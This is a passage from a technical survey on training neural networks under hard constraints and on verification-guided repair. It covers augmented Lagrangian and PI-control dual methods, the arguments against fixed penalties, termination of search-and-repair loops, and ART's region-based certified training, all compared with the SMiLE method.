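where the dash means the rate of change over time. Together they give x″ − 2x′ + x = 0. The solutions of such an equation grow or shrink like e^(rt), where the number r, an eigenvalue, here solves r² − 2r + 1 = 0. Both roots are +1, so every small error grows. Starting from x = 1 and λ = 0, x equals (1 + t)e^t, which exceeds 80 by time 3.

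Platt and Barr explain this behaviour by comparing the combined descent on the weights and ascent on the multiplier to the motion of a mass on a spring. The curvature of the Lagrangian in the direction of the weights acts as friction. In this example the curvature is −2, so the friction is negative and speeds the mass up.

Adding 2x² to the Lagrangian fixes the problem. The extra term is zero wherever the constraint holds, so the solution stays the same, but the curvature rises from −2 to +2. The equation becomes x″ + 2x′ + x = 0, and both eigenvalues are −1. From the same start, x is about −0.1 at time 3 and continues towards zero. The dual optimum is now also correct, because the minimum of x² + λx over x is −λ²/4, which is highest at λ = 0, with value zero.

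Adding a quadratic penalty to a Lagrangian gives an augmented Lagrangian. Here the method is stable when the coefficient of the x² penalty is above 1, but a large coefficient slows it down. With 11x², the eigenvalues are about −20 and −0.05, so the error along one direction disappears almost at once, but the error along the other takes about twenty times as long to fade as with 2x².

Platt and Barr give a general version for equality constraints. If the quadratic penalty is strong enough, the friction is positive in a region around each constrained minimum that meets the usual regularity conditions, and a path that stays in that region converges to the minimum. The penalty can usually be much weaker than one that enforces the constraint without a multiplier.

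They tried this on the problem of decoding a noisy table of numbers into a table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and column. The plain multiplier method oscillated without settling. Penalty strengths from 0.02 to 2 all damped the oscillations, and a strength of 0.2 was enough for both 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 tables.

Updating the multiplier after each gradient step is just as old. Bertsekas (1975) mentions several such variants of the augmented Lagrangian method and proves local convergence for versions that minimise exactly or approximately with a sufficiently large constant penalty. *On Penalty and Multiplier Methods for Constrained Minimization* (Bertsekas, 1976) gives global convergence results for non-convex problems. These results concern methods that solve a minimisation problem before each multiplier update, so they do not carry over automatically to single gradient steps.

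### Optimistic dual steps

Ordinary dual ascent reacts only to the current violation. Optimistic dual ascent also reacts to how the violation has changed since the last step:

new λ = max(0, λ + η·g(now) + ω·[g(now) − g(before)]).

Engineers call this rule proportional-integral (PI) control. Suppose the violation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, with η = 0.1 and ω = 1. The ordinary term raises λ by 0.03, but the added term lowers it by 0.2. The multiplier therefore starts to fall before the weights reach the boundary, which reduces overshooting.

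Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that this rule has the same effect as a quadratic penalty. A gradient step on an augmented Lagrangian with penalty strength c uses λ + c·g as its multiplier. Between steps, this multiplier changes by η·g(now) + c·[g(now) − g(before)], which is the optimistic update with ω = c.

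For equality constraints, the two methods therefore move the weights along the same path if they start from matching multipliers. This remains true for Adam and any other optimiser that uses only gradients. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien confirmed it numerically by minimising x²/2 subject to e^x = e, starting from x = 2.

For inequality constraints the paths can differ, because the methods cut off negative multipliers at different points. Their theorem is then about which solutions attract nearby iterates. With a large enough ω and small enough step sizes, gradient descent with optimistic dual steps converges to any strict local solution from a nearby start, provided that

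- the objective and constraints are twice differentiable;
- every constraint that holds with equality has a positive multiplier;
- the gradients of those constraints are linearly independent;
- the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction along those constraints.

Conversely, every point that attracts iterates in this way is a local solution. Once the weights are close to such a point, the error shrinks by roughly a constant factor per step. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show convergence from any starting point only for convex problems with linear equality constraints.

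The equivalence also depends on taking a single gradient step on the weights between dual steps. If there are several, only the first matches a step on the augmented Lagrangian, and the others descend on the plain Lagrangian, which may curve downwards near the solution. Choosing ω is also difficult, because too small a value leaves some solutions unstable, too large a value slows progress, and the threshold depends on the unknown solution. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien therefore suggest borrowing a schedule from augmented Lagrangian methods. In their test, they doubled ω whenever the violation had not fallen by at least 1% since the previous step, unless the violation was already below 0.01.

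### Strong duality without convexity

The quadratic term restores strong duality for a geometric reason. Let p(u) be the best objective value after relaxing the constraint from g ≤ 0 to g ≤ u. A plain Lagrangian has no duality gap if some straight line touches the curve p at u = 0 and lies on or below it everywhere. An augmented Lagrangian needs only a parabola that does so. In the example above, where the relaxed constraint is x = u, the curve is p(u) = −u². No line stays below this curve, but the parabola −2u² does, and it touches the curve at u = 0.

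Rockafellar (1974), in *Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Functions*, developed this theory for non-convex problems, and Boero and colleagues apply it to machine learning. In their problem, a network minimises an average loss while other average losses stay within limits. Their method, AL-CoLe, has strong duality under four conditions:

- the objective cannot fall below some fixed value;
- the set of permitted weights is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary;
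- the losses change continuously with the weights;
- the weights that nearly satisfy the constraints and have a low enough objective form a closed and bounded set.

These conditions prevent p from jumping at u = 0. If a tiny relaxation could lower the objective by a large amount, minimising the penalised objective would always lead to a tiny violation. ReLU networks satisfy the continuity condition. The dual optimum may still be reached only in the limit, as the penalty strength grows without bound. To show that finite values attain it, Boero and colleagues also assume twice-differentiable losses and conditions on slopes and curvature at the solution. They give sigmoid activations as an example that is smooth enough. ReLU activations have kinks, so they don't meet the smoothness requirement.

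The analysis also bounds the error from training on a sample. With enough data, the constraint violation and the loss of performance on the whole population both become as small as desired. Earlier results for plain Lagrangians left an error in performance that more data could not remove.

The theorem about the weights has the demanding condition that each round minimises the augmented Lagrangian over the whole network almost to its global minimum, with an error that shrinks to zero. The weights then approach feasibility, and also optimality if the multipliers are bounded. Strong duality makes the primal and dual optimal values equal, but it doesn't make either easier to find.

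Boero and colleagues tested AL-CoLe on Compas, the reoffending dataset also used in the SMiLE experiments. They limited how much predictions could change on average when a protected attribute changed. With the same hyperparameters, the multipliers oscillated under the plain Lagrangian and moved smoothly under the augmented one. The final network trained with the augmented Lagrangian was slightly more accurate, and switching gender changed 1.5% of its predictions, compared with 7.6% for the final network trained with the plain Lagrangian.

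Choosing at random among the networks from different steps of the plain method worked about as well, but requires storing many networks. The experiment supports the claim that the quadratic term damps oscillations. A limit on an average still allows large changes for individual people, so the experiment does not provide the kind of guarantee SMiLE is meant to provide.

### The case against fixed penalties

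Multipliers can oscillate or diverge, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using a fixed penalty instead when requirements are not negotiable. They mainly criticize losses of the form J + c·g with a fixed coefficient c, where g enters the loss even when the constraint holds.

Their counterexample is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x = ε. No coefficient c makes this point the minimum of cos x + c·sin x, because that function is concave over the whole interval and its minimum is always at an end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint with unnecessary slack and has the worst possible objective.

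Plain descent and ascent also fail here, for the same reason as with −x². With PI control and enough damping, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the solution at every value of ε they tested.

They explicitly exempt classical penalties on the violation itself, such as those in SpecRepair and SMiLE. The exemption is justified. For example, when ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6 and its multiplier is about 0.58. With the hinge penalty μ·max(0, sin x − 0.5), this solution is a local minimum for every μ above 0.58, and the global minimum once μ exceeds about 1.73.

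The starting point still matters. At x = π/2 the slope of sin x is zero, so the penalty has no effect there however large μ becomes. Gradient steps that start at this point stay there, so the weights converge but violate the constraint, and the multiplier keeps growing.

The second argument is that a penalty coefficient is hard to tune, because it sets the trade-off between the objective and the constraint rather than the level the constraint should reach. In one example, a search over coefficients took seven complete training runs to remove half of a network's weights, whereas a Lagrangian method can reach the target in a single run.

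In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, first as the fixed coefficient and then as the dual rate. None of the coefficients came within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the dual rates did. The Lagrangian networks were 84% accurate at the target, while the fixed coefficient that came closest to it gave 74% accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient. Updating the multiplier added about 5% to the training time in this test.

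They also argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability. Anyone can check a stated limit of 1%, and raising it to 2% is a visible change. Lowering a penalty coefficient can have the same effect while looking like ordinary tuning.

Some of the objections Ramirez and colleagues consider are about when to use constraints at all. These objections are that a penalty suits a preference with no natural threshold, and that a fixed coefficient is simple and often works well enough. They accept this for soft preferences, but not where a model must meet a limit.

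A harder objection is that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when random batches of data make the measured violation noisy. They reply that the solution is better constrained methods, since a penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex. This is only partly convincing, because their own counterexample needed an extra damping coefficient. But that coefficient is easier to choose than a penalty, because every value above a threshold allows local convergence with suitable step sizes.

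The last objection is that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data. Penalty methods have the same weakness. In repair, the verifier addresses it by checking every input the property covers.

### Which results apply to SMiLE

Lagrangian training has a history among SMiLE's creators. One of them, Michele Lombardi, had earlier worked on Fioretto, Mak and colleagues (2020), *A Lagrangian Dual Framework for Deep Neural Networks with Constraints*, which uses duality to encourage networks to satisfy hard constraints. The theorems fit SMiLE's projector, which removes one stored counterexample by gradient steps on the output layer and the bounds, as follows:

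| Result | Main requirement | Fit with the projector |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | Global minima while the penalty strength grows without limit | The penalty is a hinge, and each value of λ gets one gradient step |
| Exact hinge penalty | A weight above the multiplier at the solution | Gives the location of the minimum, not the path to it |
| Dual ascent | A convex problem and full minimisation | The problem is not convex, and λ cannot fall |
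| Optimistic dual ascent | A smooth constraint, small steps and a nearby start | The hinge has a kink, and there is no optimistic term |
| AL-CoLe's strong duality | Continuity and bounded sets | The conditions hold, but the projector does not use an augmented Lagrangian |

The lack of convexity comes from multiplying output weights by bounds. In the earlier one-coordinate example, the output difference is w times the length of the box, and it may not exceed 0.4. A weight of 2 with a length of 0.2 satisfies this limit, as does a weight of 0.2 with a length of 2. Averaging the two points gives a weight and a length of 1.1, and their product, 1.21, exceeds the limit.

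This non-convexity is mild when the bounds are constant or linear, as in the robustness experiments. The output difference for a stored counterexample is then a quadratic function of the weights that the projector changes, and so is the squared distance it minimises. The S-lemma guarantees strong duality for a quadratic objective with one quadratic inequality, provided some point satisfies the inequality strictly. Setting the output weights to zero gives such a point whenever the tolerance ε is positive. The limit on the opposite side causes no difficulty, because the solution lies exactly on the violated limit.

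In the one-coordinate example, the smallest curvature of the Lagrangian is 2 − 1.41λ. This is positive at the solution's multiplier of about 0.62, so the plain Lagrangian has its minimum at the solution. Strong duality also makes the hinge penalty exact for every penalty weight above that multiplier. With ReLUs in the bounds, as in the fairness and monotonicity experiments, the output difference is not quadratic, so this argument does not apply.

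For the projector with linear bounds, convergence is therefore the uncertain claim. The hinge changes the dynamics and can help or harm. Applied to "minimise −x² subject to x = 0", SMiLE's rule uses |x| as the violation. With very small steps and equal rates for both variables, λ never grows large enough to stop x, which grows exactly as it does under the plain Lagrangian. If λ's rate is twice that of x, x rises from 1 to about 4.8, then returns to zero and stays there, whereas under the plain Lagrangian it would overshoot zero and oscillate ever more widely. When x reaches zero, λ is about 15, although any positive value would hold x there.

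Real steps are finite, which causes a further problem. In the convex example, minimising (θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1, suppose plain gradient steps start from θ = 2 and λ = 0. If both rates are 0.1, θ approaches 1 from above without ever reaching it, and the violation is still about 0.0003 after 100 steps. If the dual rate is 1 instead, λ has risen to 4.3 by the time θ first crosses the limit, and θ then jumps back and forth as in the projector's example. The jumps never stop, because the distance term moves θ up by at least 0.2 whenever it is at or below 1. A run can therefore end with a small violation if the dual steps are slow, or on either side of the limit if they are fast. Steps that shrink over time would reduce the jumps.

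If the weights did settle, however, the stored counterexample would no longer violate the property. The output difference equals the output weights multiplied by the difference between the two embeddings. For the properties in the SMiLE experiments, a violation is possible only if the embeddings differ, and then changing the output weights changes the violation. So the penalty's gradient is nonzero as long as the violation lasts, unlike in SpecRepair, where inactive ReLUs can make it zero. If the weights settled at a violating point, λ would keep growing until the penalty moved them away from it.

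A small change would bring the projector closer to a proven method. It could replace the hinge loss with the Lagrangian, and its dual step could use the signed violation, including slack, and add the optimistic term. For linear bounds, the result of Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien would then guarantee local convergence for plain gradient descent, provided the rates are suitable and the solution meets their conditions. The projector already takes one primal step per dual step, as their result requires. It would still need to start near the solution, and rounding or stopping early could leave a small violation.

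Even this would cover only one call to the projector, because the next call has a different counterexample and so solves a different problem. It would not show whether the sequence of calls ends.

The training phase, which Francobaldi and colleagues' sentence describes, is further from what the theorems assume, because it uses random batches of data and the counterexample changes during the run. SMiLE keeps each counterexample until it is resolved, even if a worse one has appeared elsewhere. If the generator instead supplied the worst counterexample before every step, the steps would at least follow one fixed function, the largest violation over all pairs of inputs. The classical results therefore do not establish that SMiLE's training phase converges to a local optimum.

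SMiLE's final proofs hold even when the gradient steps fail to converge, because they come from the generator and don't depend on how the weights were found. Failed convergence leads to extra searches, extra changes to the weights, or a run that ends without a proof. The projector could avoid some of these problems by storing the closest weights at which the counterexample was resolved and returning those instead of the last ones.

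## Termination of the search-and-repair loop

Even after a repair step removes every known counterexample, the next search can find a new one. Boetius and colleagues studied whether this outer loop of search and repair must end. They assumed that every repair step succeeds, so their results concern the number of rounds, not the gradient steps within a round. Whether the loop ends depends on the model, the set of inputs and which counterexamples the verifier returns.

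### One constraint for every input

Repair is a robust optimisation problem with one constraint, s(θ, x) ≥ 0, for every input x that Q allows. Here s(θ, x) is the value of the satisfaction function for a network with weights θ and input x. The repair step enforces these constraints only at the counterexamples found so far. Fewer constraints leave more weights to choose from, so the minimum of the objective J is at most that of the full problem. If the verifier then proves the property, the current weights satisfy all the constraints, and no other safe weights have a lower J. The loop therefore returns an optimal repair whenever it ends, provided that the repair step finds a global minimum. If the step finds only a local minimum, the result is a local minimum of the full problem.

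The loop stops as soon as a network satisfies the property, so every network before the last one violates it. Interrupting the loop therefore yields an unsafe network, however many rounds it has run.

*Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles* (2008) shows that the same alternation converges to a robust optimum for convex problems if each search finds the worst case. However, convergence does not guarantee termination, since the weights can approach a safe value forever without reaching it.

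### Models for which the loop ends

Boetius and colleagues proved termination for two kinds of model. Both proofs assume an optimal verifier, which always returns the input with the largest violation.

One proof shows that the loop terminates when s is linear in x and Q describes a bounded region with flat sides. Models with linear s include linear regression, linear support vector machines and deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. A linear function on such a region reaches its minimum at a corner, so the worst counterexample is a corner. Once a corner is on the list, every later repair satisfies the property there, so the verifier cannot return it again. The loop ends after at most one repair per corner, whatever the objective J.

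The other proof covers single ReLU neurons and linear classifiers when Q gives each input coordinate a lower and an upper limit. As one coordinate increases and the others stay fixed, the output either never rises or never falls. From any worst input, one can therefore move each coordinate in turn to one of its limits without reducing the violation, which gives a corner that is just as bad. If the verifier returns such corners, the loop ends for the same reason as before.

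These guarantees can be very loose. A region with five inputs, each between two limits, has 32 corners, but a region with 784 pixels has about 10^236.

The corner argument is more useful when there are few inputs. Boetius and colleagues applied it to learned database indexes, in which a straight line predicts a key's position in a sorted list. Each property covers an interval of keys, so checking its two ends is enough. They put all these constraints into a single quadratic program and solved it without a loop. When predictions had to be within 100 positions of the truth, 72% of the 100 models satisfied their properties afterwards, compared with 58% for SpecRepair and 30% for an older method, Ouroboros. The quadratic program fails only if no straight line meets the requirements with a margin of 0.01. SpecRepair had only two rounds and Ouroboros five, so their failures don't show that their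 loops would run forever.

### A loop that runs away

With unbounded inputs, the loop can run forever even if the verifier is optimal. The simplest example from Boetius and colleagues has one weight θ and two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x). The outputs must sum to at least 1 for every real number x, and the repair minimizes J = max(0, −θ). The best repair is θ = −1, where J = 1.

The loop starts from a weight with an objective value of zero, such as θ = 0. Both outputs are then zero at x = 0, so the verifier can return this input as a counterexample. Raising θ to 1 removes the counterexample and keeps the objective at zero, but both outputs are now zero at x = 1. The next repair raises θ to 2, and so on. Each repair is optimal for the known counterexamples but moves the weight further from the solution.

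Boetius and colleagues extended this to a network with two weights, where whether the loop ends depends on which of several equally good repairs it selects. They also gave a version with a standard fully connected network, but there the repair is allowed to change only one weight. Gradient-based repair fails where the violation is flat, so on these examples it would fail before it could loop.

The examples depend on inputs that can grow without limit, which practical properties do not allow. Although Property 2 of ACAS Xu sets no upper limit on the distance to the intruder, the networks accept only a limited range of distances.

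### Why bounded inputs are harder to settle

For neural networks with bounded inputs, Boetius and colleagues could prove neither termination nor non-termination. A network's worst input can lie anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change, so a termination proof cannot rely on exhausting a finite list of corners. Their argument for non-termination also fails here, because counterexamples in a bounded region cannot diverge to infinity.

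They can, however, move by ever smaller steps. Consider a network with the output

max(0, x − θ) + max(0, θ − x) + θ − 1,

which equals |x − θ| + θ − 1. Require it to be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and let J = |θ|. At θ = 0 the worst input is x = 0, and the smallest repair there is θ = ½. The worst input is then x = ½, which leads to θ = ¾, then ⅞, and so on. Only weights of 1 or more are safe, and the loop never reaches them.

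In this network, θ sets three biases at once, but the loop can still fail to terminate if they vary separately. If the output is max(0, x − a) + max(0, b − x) + d and the objective is |a| + 2|b − a| + 2|d − a + 1|, the repairs that minimize the objective keep a = b and d = a − 1, so they follow the same sequence as before. This objective is a distance from the original biases, though an unusual one. Bounded inputs and an optimal verifier therefore do not guarantee termination for every objective. The example does not show whether the loop terminates in the practical case, where all the weights can change and J is a training loss or the ordinary distance.

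In 2024, Boetius and Leue still wrote that the loop has no general guarantee of termination. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* makes the same point about fine-tuning in 2026, citing the 2023 analysis. ReachECO, the method introduced there, has a termination proof. Its controllers divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take one action in each, the repair chooses from finitely many actions, and the analysis covers a fixed number of steps. ReachECO can still return "unknown", and the proof does not cover gradient repair of ordinary networks.

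### Early-exit verifiers and the midpoint example

Most available verifiers are early-exit, meaning they stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues proved that with such a verifier the loop may run forever, even for a linear model. Their example starts from θ = 0 and minimizes J = |θ| subject to θ ≥ x for every x between 0 and 1.

An optimal verifier returns x = 1, so the smallest repair sets θ = 1 and the next call proves the property. An early-exit verifier might instead return the midpoint of the interval where the property fails. The first counterexample is then ½, and the repair sets θ = ½. The next counterexamples are ¾, ⅞ and ¹⁵⁄₁₆. The violation halves in every round but never reaches zero.

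The sequence in the proof by Boetius and colleagues is worse. Their verifier returns ½ − 1/(N + 2) in round N, which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on. The weight approaches ½, so the property still fails for about half of the inputs. The violations this verifier finds shrink towards zero while much larger ones remain, whereas the midpoint verifier always finds a violation at least half as large as the largest one.

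### Repairing with a margin

A small change ends the loop in both cases. Suppose each repair sets θ to x + 0.01 instead of x, while the verifier still checks only θ ≥ x. With midpoints as counterexamples, θ goes through 0.51, 0.765, 0.893, 0.956 and 0.988 to 1.004, and the sixth repair makes the model safe. Each repair raises θ by more than 0.01, so the loop ends within 100 repairs for any choice of counterexamples. The total change to θ is slightly larger than necessary. If the verifier also checked the stricter requirement θ ≥ x + 0.01, the original problem would return with a different limit.

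The same idea works for neural networks if the inputs and weights stay in closed, bounded regions, the loop keeps every counterexample, and each repair achieves s ≥ m at all of them, for a fixed margin m. Because s is continuous on these regions, there is a distance δ such that changing the weights by less than δ changes s by less than m at every input.

For any two rounds, the earlier weights violate the property at the counterexample found next, so s is negative there. The later weights give s ≥ m at the same input. The two values of s differ by more than m, so the two sets of weights are at least δ apart. A bounded region can contain only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must end.

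This argument also holds for early-exit verifiers, and it doesn't require the repairs to minimise J. But it gives no useful limit on the number of rounds, because the number of points that fit grows exponentially with the number of weights. It also assumes that a repair with this margin exists and that the gradient steps reach it.

Margins have a longer history in semi-infinite programming, which studies problems with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. According to *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (2011), methods that enforce constraints only at selected points do not reach a feasible solution in finitely many rounds. Mitsos and Tsoukalas (2014), in *Global optimization of generalized semi-infinite programs*, tighten the constraints by a margin and reduce the margin if the tightened problem has no solution. They also reduce it after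 finding a feasible point, to get closer to the optimum. Their algorithm ends with a feasible, nearly optimal solution if some nearly optimal point strictly satisfies the constraints. It also requires solving every subproblem globally, which is impractical for most networks.

### Optimal and early-exit verifiers in practice

Boetius and colleagues tested whether early-exit verifiers cause trouble in practice. They modified the verifier ERAN so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue to the worst one, and used SpecRepair's retraining to remove the counterexamples. The benchmarks were:

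- 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2;
- 50 groups of 25 MNIST images around which a classifier had to be robust;
- 100 groups of ten inputs for the small collision-detection network;
- 50 small networks that choose the block of a database index in which to look for a key.

The table combines the success rates from their experiments with percentages from Boetius and colleagues' conference slides. They counted runtimes within 30 seconds of each other as equal.

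| Benchmark | Repaired: optimal / early-exit | Less time: optimal / early-exit | Fewer rounds: optimal / early-exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 28 / 34 | 0% / 97% | 79% / 18% |
| MNIST | 48 / 50 | 6% / 86% | 56% / 20% |
| Collision detection | 90 / 90 | 9% / 10% | 56% / 28% |
| Database index | 46 / 46 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Using the worst counterexamples reduced the number of rounds. On ACAS Xu, the optimal verifier needed fewer rounds than the early-exit verifier on 27 of the 34 networks and the same number on one. It ran out of time on the other six, which correspond to the 18% of cases in which the early-exit verifier needed fewer rounds. But each optimal search took so much longer that the early-exit verifier was faster overall on 33 of the 34 networks. On the two benchmarks with smaller networks, the choice of verifier made little difference to the runtime.

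Falsifiers can be even faster than the early-exit verifier. For MNIST, Boetius and colleagues used BIM, which follows the network's gradient from ten random starting points. It was about ten times faster and sometimes found larger violations. Starting with BIM and finishing with the early-exit verifier was fastest in 70% of MNIST cases, while the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%. On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples. SpecRepair's falsifier worked there, but it sometimes increased the number of rounds or slowed the final verification. Accuracy after repair hardly depended on the search method. On MNIST, for example, the median was 97.4% or 97.5% with every method.

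None of these experiments showed signs of an endless loop. The non-termination proof relies on a verifier that repeatedly returns unhelpful counterexamples, and nothing makes a real search do so. The repairs also used a margin of 0.0001, which may help, but in the one-weight example such a margin still allows up to 10,000 rounds. Boetius and colleagues leave for future work the question of why the loop ends so reliably with early-exit verifiers.

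### What this means for SMiLE

SMiLE's generator compromises between the two kinds of verifier by searching for the worst counterexample but accepting a weaker one if it reaches its time limit. The ACAS Xu and MNIST results support using this compromise to save time. The loop ended in a proof for all 39 networks that Francobaldi and colleagues trained, but no theorem guarantees that it will do so for other networks.

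Besides the generator, another obstacle to such a theorem is that SMiLE stores only one counterexample at a time. Every termination argument above requires later repairs to satisfy the property at all earlier counterexamples. If they don't, the loop can cycle even if each search finds the worst case, as in the SMLE example with a memory of one embedding.

SMiLE could meet the conditions of the margin argument if posttraining kept all its abstracted counterexamples and the projector used a slightly stricter limit than the generator. The weights would also have to stay bounded and the generator would have to finish its searches. Finally, the projector would have to succeed on all the stored counterexamples, which becomes harder as their number grows.

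For the MNIST networks, whose bounds are linear, the loop would terminate without a margin if the generator always returned a worst counterexample at a corner of the region of allowed image pairs. Such a counterexample exists for each record of touched bounds, because the output difference is then linear in the two images. There are finitely many corners and records, so the generator would eventually run out of new counterexamples, though the number of possibilities is extremely large.

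### The complexity of repair and the effect of rounding

Termination matters only if a repair exists, and deciding whether one exists can be hard. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studies whether changing at most k weights can make a network satisfy a property with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs.

If the changed weights can take only finitely many values, such as those of an 8-bit format, the problem belongs to Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems of the form "there is a choice such that, for every response, a condition holds". Here the choice is the new weights and the responses are the inputs. One could solve it by guessing the weights correctly and then calling a complete verifier once.

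If the weights can be any real numbers that satisfy linear constraints, Wurm places the problem in ∃∀ℝ, a class of the same form but with polynomial conditions on real numbers. Verification multiplies unknown inputs by known weights, so its conditions are linear once the on/off pattern of the ReLUs is fixed. In repair the weights are also unknown, so the conditions contain products of unknowns.

Both results are upper bounds on the difficulty. Wurm conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in each class but does not prove it. When k = 0, the problem is ordinary verification, so repair is at least as hard as verification in the worst case.

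The loop must also terminate if there are only finitely many possible weight settings, provided it keeps all its counterexamples and each repair satisfies the property at every one of them. It then never returns to weights it has already rejected, so it eventually has none left to try. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, the midpoint loop ends after 54 repairs because the next midpoint rounds to 1. For a network with many weights, however, the number of possible settings is far too large for this guarantee to be useful.

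Wurm warns that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and round them afterwards, which changes the problem being solved. A repair often ends at the boundary of the property, where a small rounding error can bring the violation back. If θ must be at least 1 and the storage format only holds multiples of 0.3, rounding to the nearest value turns a correct repair of θ = 1 into an unsafe 0.9.

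Rounding errors in many weights can also add up. Suppose a neuron has 784 inputs between 0 and 1, and its weights are stored in steps of 0.01. Rounding can change each weight by up to 0.005 and the neuron's weighted sum by up to 3.92, far more than a margin of 0.0001 covers. The final verification must therefore use the rounded weights. If it fails, the next repair has to search among weights that the format can store, since rounding another continuous solution could cause the same failure.

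## ART and reachability: losses computed over whole regions

Some methods avoid the cycle of new counterexamples and repairs by computing a set that contains every output the network can produce for a region of inputs, then reducing a loss that measures how far this set extends beyond the allowed outputs. CROWN-IBP, SMiLE's competitor on robustness, does this for small regions around training images. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) does it for all the inputs a property covers.

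### Turning a set of outputs into a loss

ART stands for Abstraction Refinement-guided Training. It handles trace properties in which Q gives each input a lower and an upper limit and R combines linear inequalities on the outputs. Each round has four steps:

1. Propagate each input region through the network, layer by layer, to get a set that contains all its outputs.
2. Find the point in this set that is furthest from the allowed outputs. Its distance is the region's loss.
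3. Add up the losses of all regions and the ordinary training loss, and take a gradient step on the weights.
4. Cut the regions with the largest losses in two.

Gradient descent works here because the bounds on the output set are computed from the weights using additions, multiplications and maxima, which are differentiable almost everywhere.

ART and SMiLE use "abstract" differently. An abstract value in ART is a set of possible values, while an abstracted counterexample in SMiLE is one pair of inputs with a record of which bounds the embeddings touch. Removing the counterexample's violation repairs the network only for that pair, whereas a loss of zero over a set in ART covers every input in the region. ART's sets are more like SMiLE's overapproximation box, but SMiLE enforces its box by clipping, while ART has to compute its sets from the weights of the whole network.

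### Gradients against violations that do not exist

The computed set is usually larger than the true set of outputs, so ART can penalise outputs that the network never produces. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 2 and one layer of two ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, a·x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

With a = 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so it satisfies the property "y is at most 1.5" for every input.

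Interval arithmetic bounds h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so it bounds y between −1 and 2. The upper bound of 2 combines the value of h₁ at x = 2 with a value of h₂ that occurs only when x is at most 1. No input produces both values, but the loss is still 0.5.

The upper limit is 2a, so gradient descent on a alone lowers a to 0.75. The loss is then zero, which proves the property. But the output at x = 2 has dropped from 1 to 0.5, even though the original network needed no repair. SMiLE's box can have a similar effect, which Francobaldi and colleagues call "over-enforcement".

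Splitting the region solves the problem without changing the network. With cuts at x = 1 and x = 1.5, interval arithmetic gives upper bounds of 1, 1.5 and 1.5 for the three pieces, and the loss is zero with a = 1.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object. For objects ahead that are stationary or approaching, "report" must score higher than "ignore". With the initial weights, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 11.875 points on the lead of "ignore", while the largest lead for any actual input is 6.375. Halving the range of each input gives four regions and lowers the bound to 9.125. ART reached a loss of zero after 11 rounds, with 76 regions.

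Splitting also changes the balance between safety and accuracy. ART sums the losses of all regions, and the four regions' leads add up to 24.5, about twice the original 11.875. Early splits can therefore act like an increase in the penalty weight, even though ART's formula weights the safety and accuracy losses equally.

Halving every input range once produces 32 regions for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image, so ART cuts along one input at a time. It uses the gradient and the width of the region to estimate which cut will reduce the loss most.

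However, tighter bounds do not always lead to better training. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that training with interval bounds often produces more certifiably robust image classifiers than training with tighter methods. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) found that training with interval bounds makes those bounds tighter, so the network becomes easier to analyse. This is useful when training a classifier from scratch, but in repair the same adaptation can alter behaviour that the user wants to keep.

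### What a loss of zero proves

A loss of zero proves the property for every input that Q allows. The regions together contain all of these inputs, and each computed set contains every output for its region, so if the largest distance from the allowed outputs is zero, no output can violate R.

ART therefore needs no separate verifier. It computes the loss before each gradient step. If the loss is zero and the accuracy is acceptable, it returns the network without further changes, so the proof applies to the final weights. The car example needs a small margin because the property requires "report" to score strictly higher, but the distance is also zero when the two scores are equal.

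A positive loss can come from a real violation or from a loose bound, so it does not show whether the network violates its specification. ART also does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach zero loss, because training can stall at a local minimum.

### ART on ACAS Xu and collision detection

Lin and colleagues tested ART on 36 ACAS Xu networks that other researchers had reported as unsafe, enforcing all the properties that apply to each. They used DeepPoly, which gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. As in the SpecRepair experiments, they sampled inputs and treated the original networks' answers as correct.

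ART proved all 36 networks safe, in an average of 69 seconds each. The repaired networks gave the same advisory as the originals on an average of 96.1% of test inputs. Without splitting, ART succeeded on 34 networks, and the average agreement was 94.5%.

ART was also applied to the nine networks that already satisfied their properties. The retrained networks disagreed with the originals on 3.75% of test inputs on average, and on 5.71% when ART did not split regions. Retraining on a sample may explain some of this disagreement, but the lower rate with splitting suggests that loose bounds also contributed.

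In another benchmark, a network predicts whether two vehicles will collide and must also satisfy 500 properties, each for a small region around one data point. The network supplied with the benchmark satisfied 328. ART trained a network that provably satisfied 481, but its accuracy was 96.83%, compared with 99.87% for the supplied network. The total loss stopped at a local minimum above zero, but the 481 proofs are still valid because each property has its own loss.

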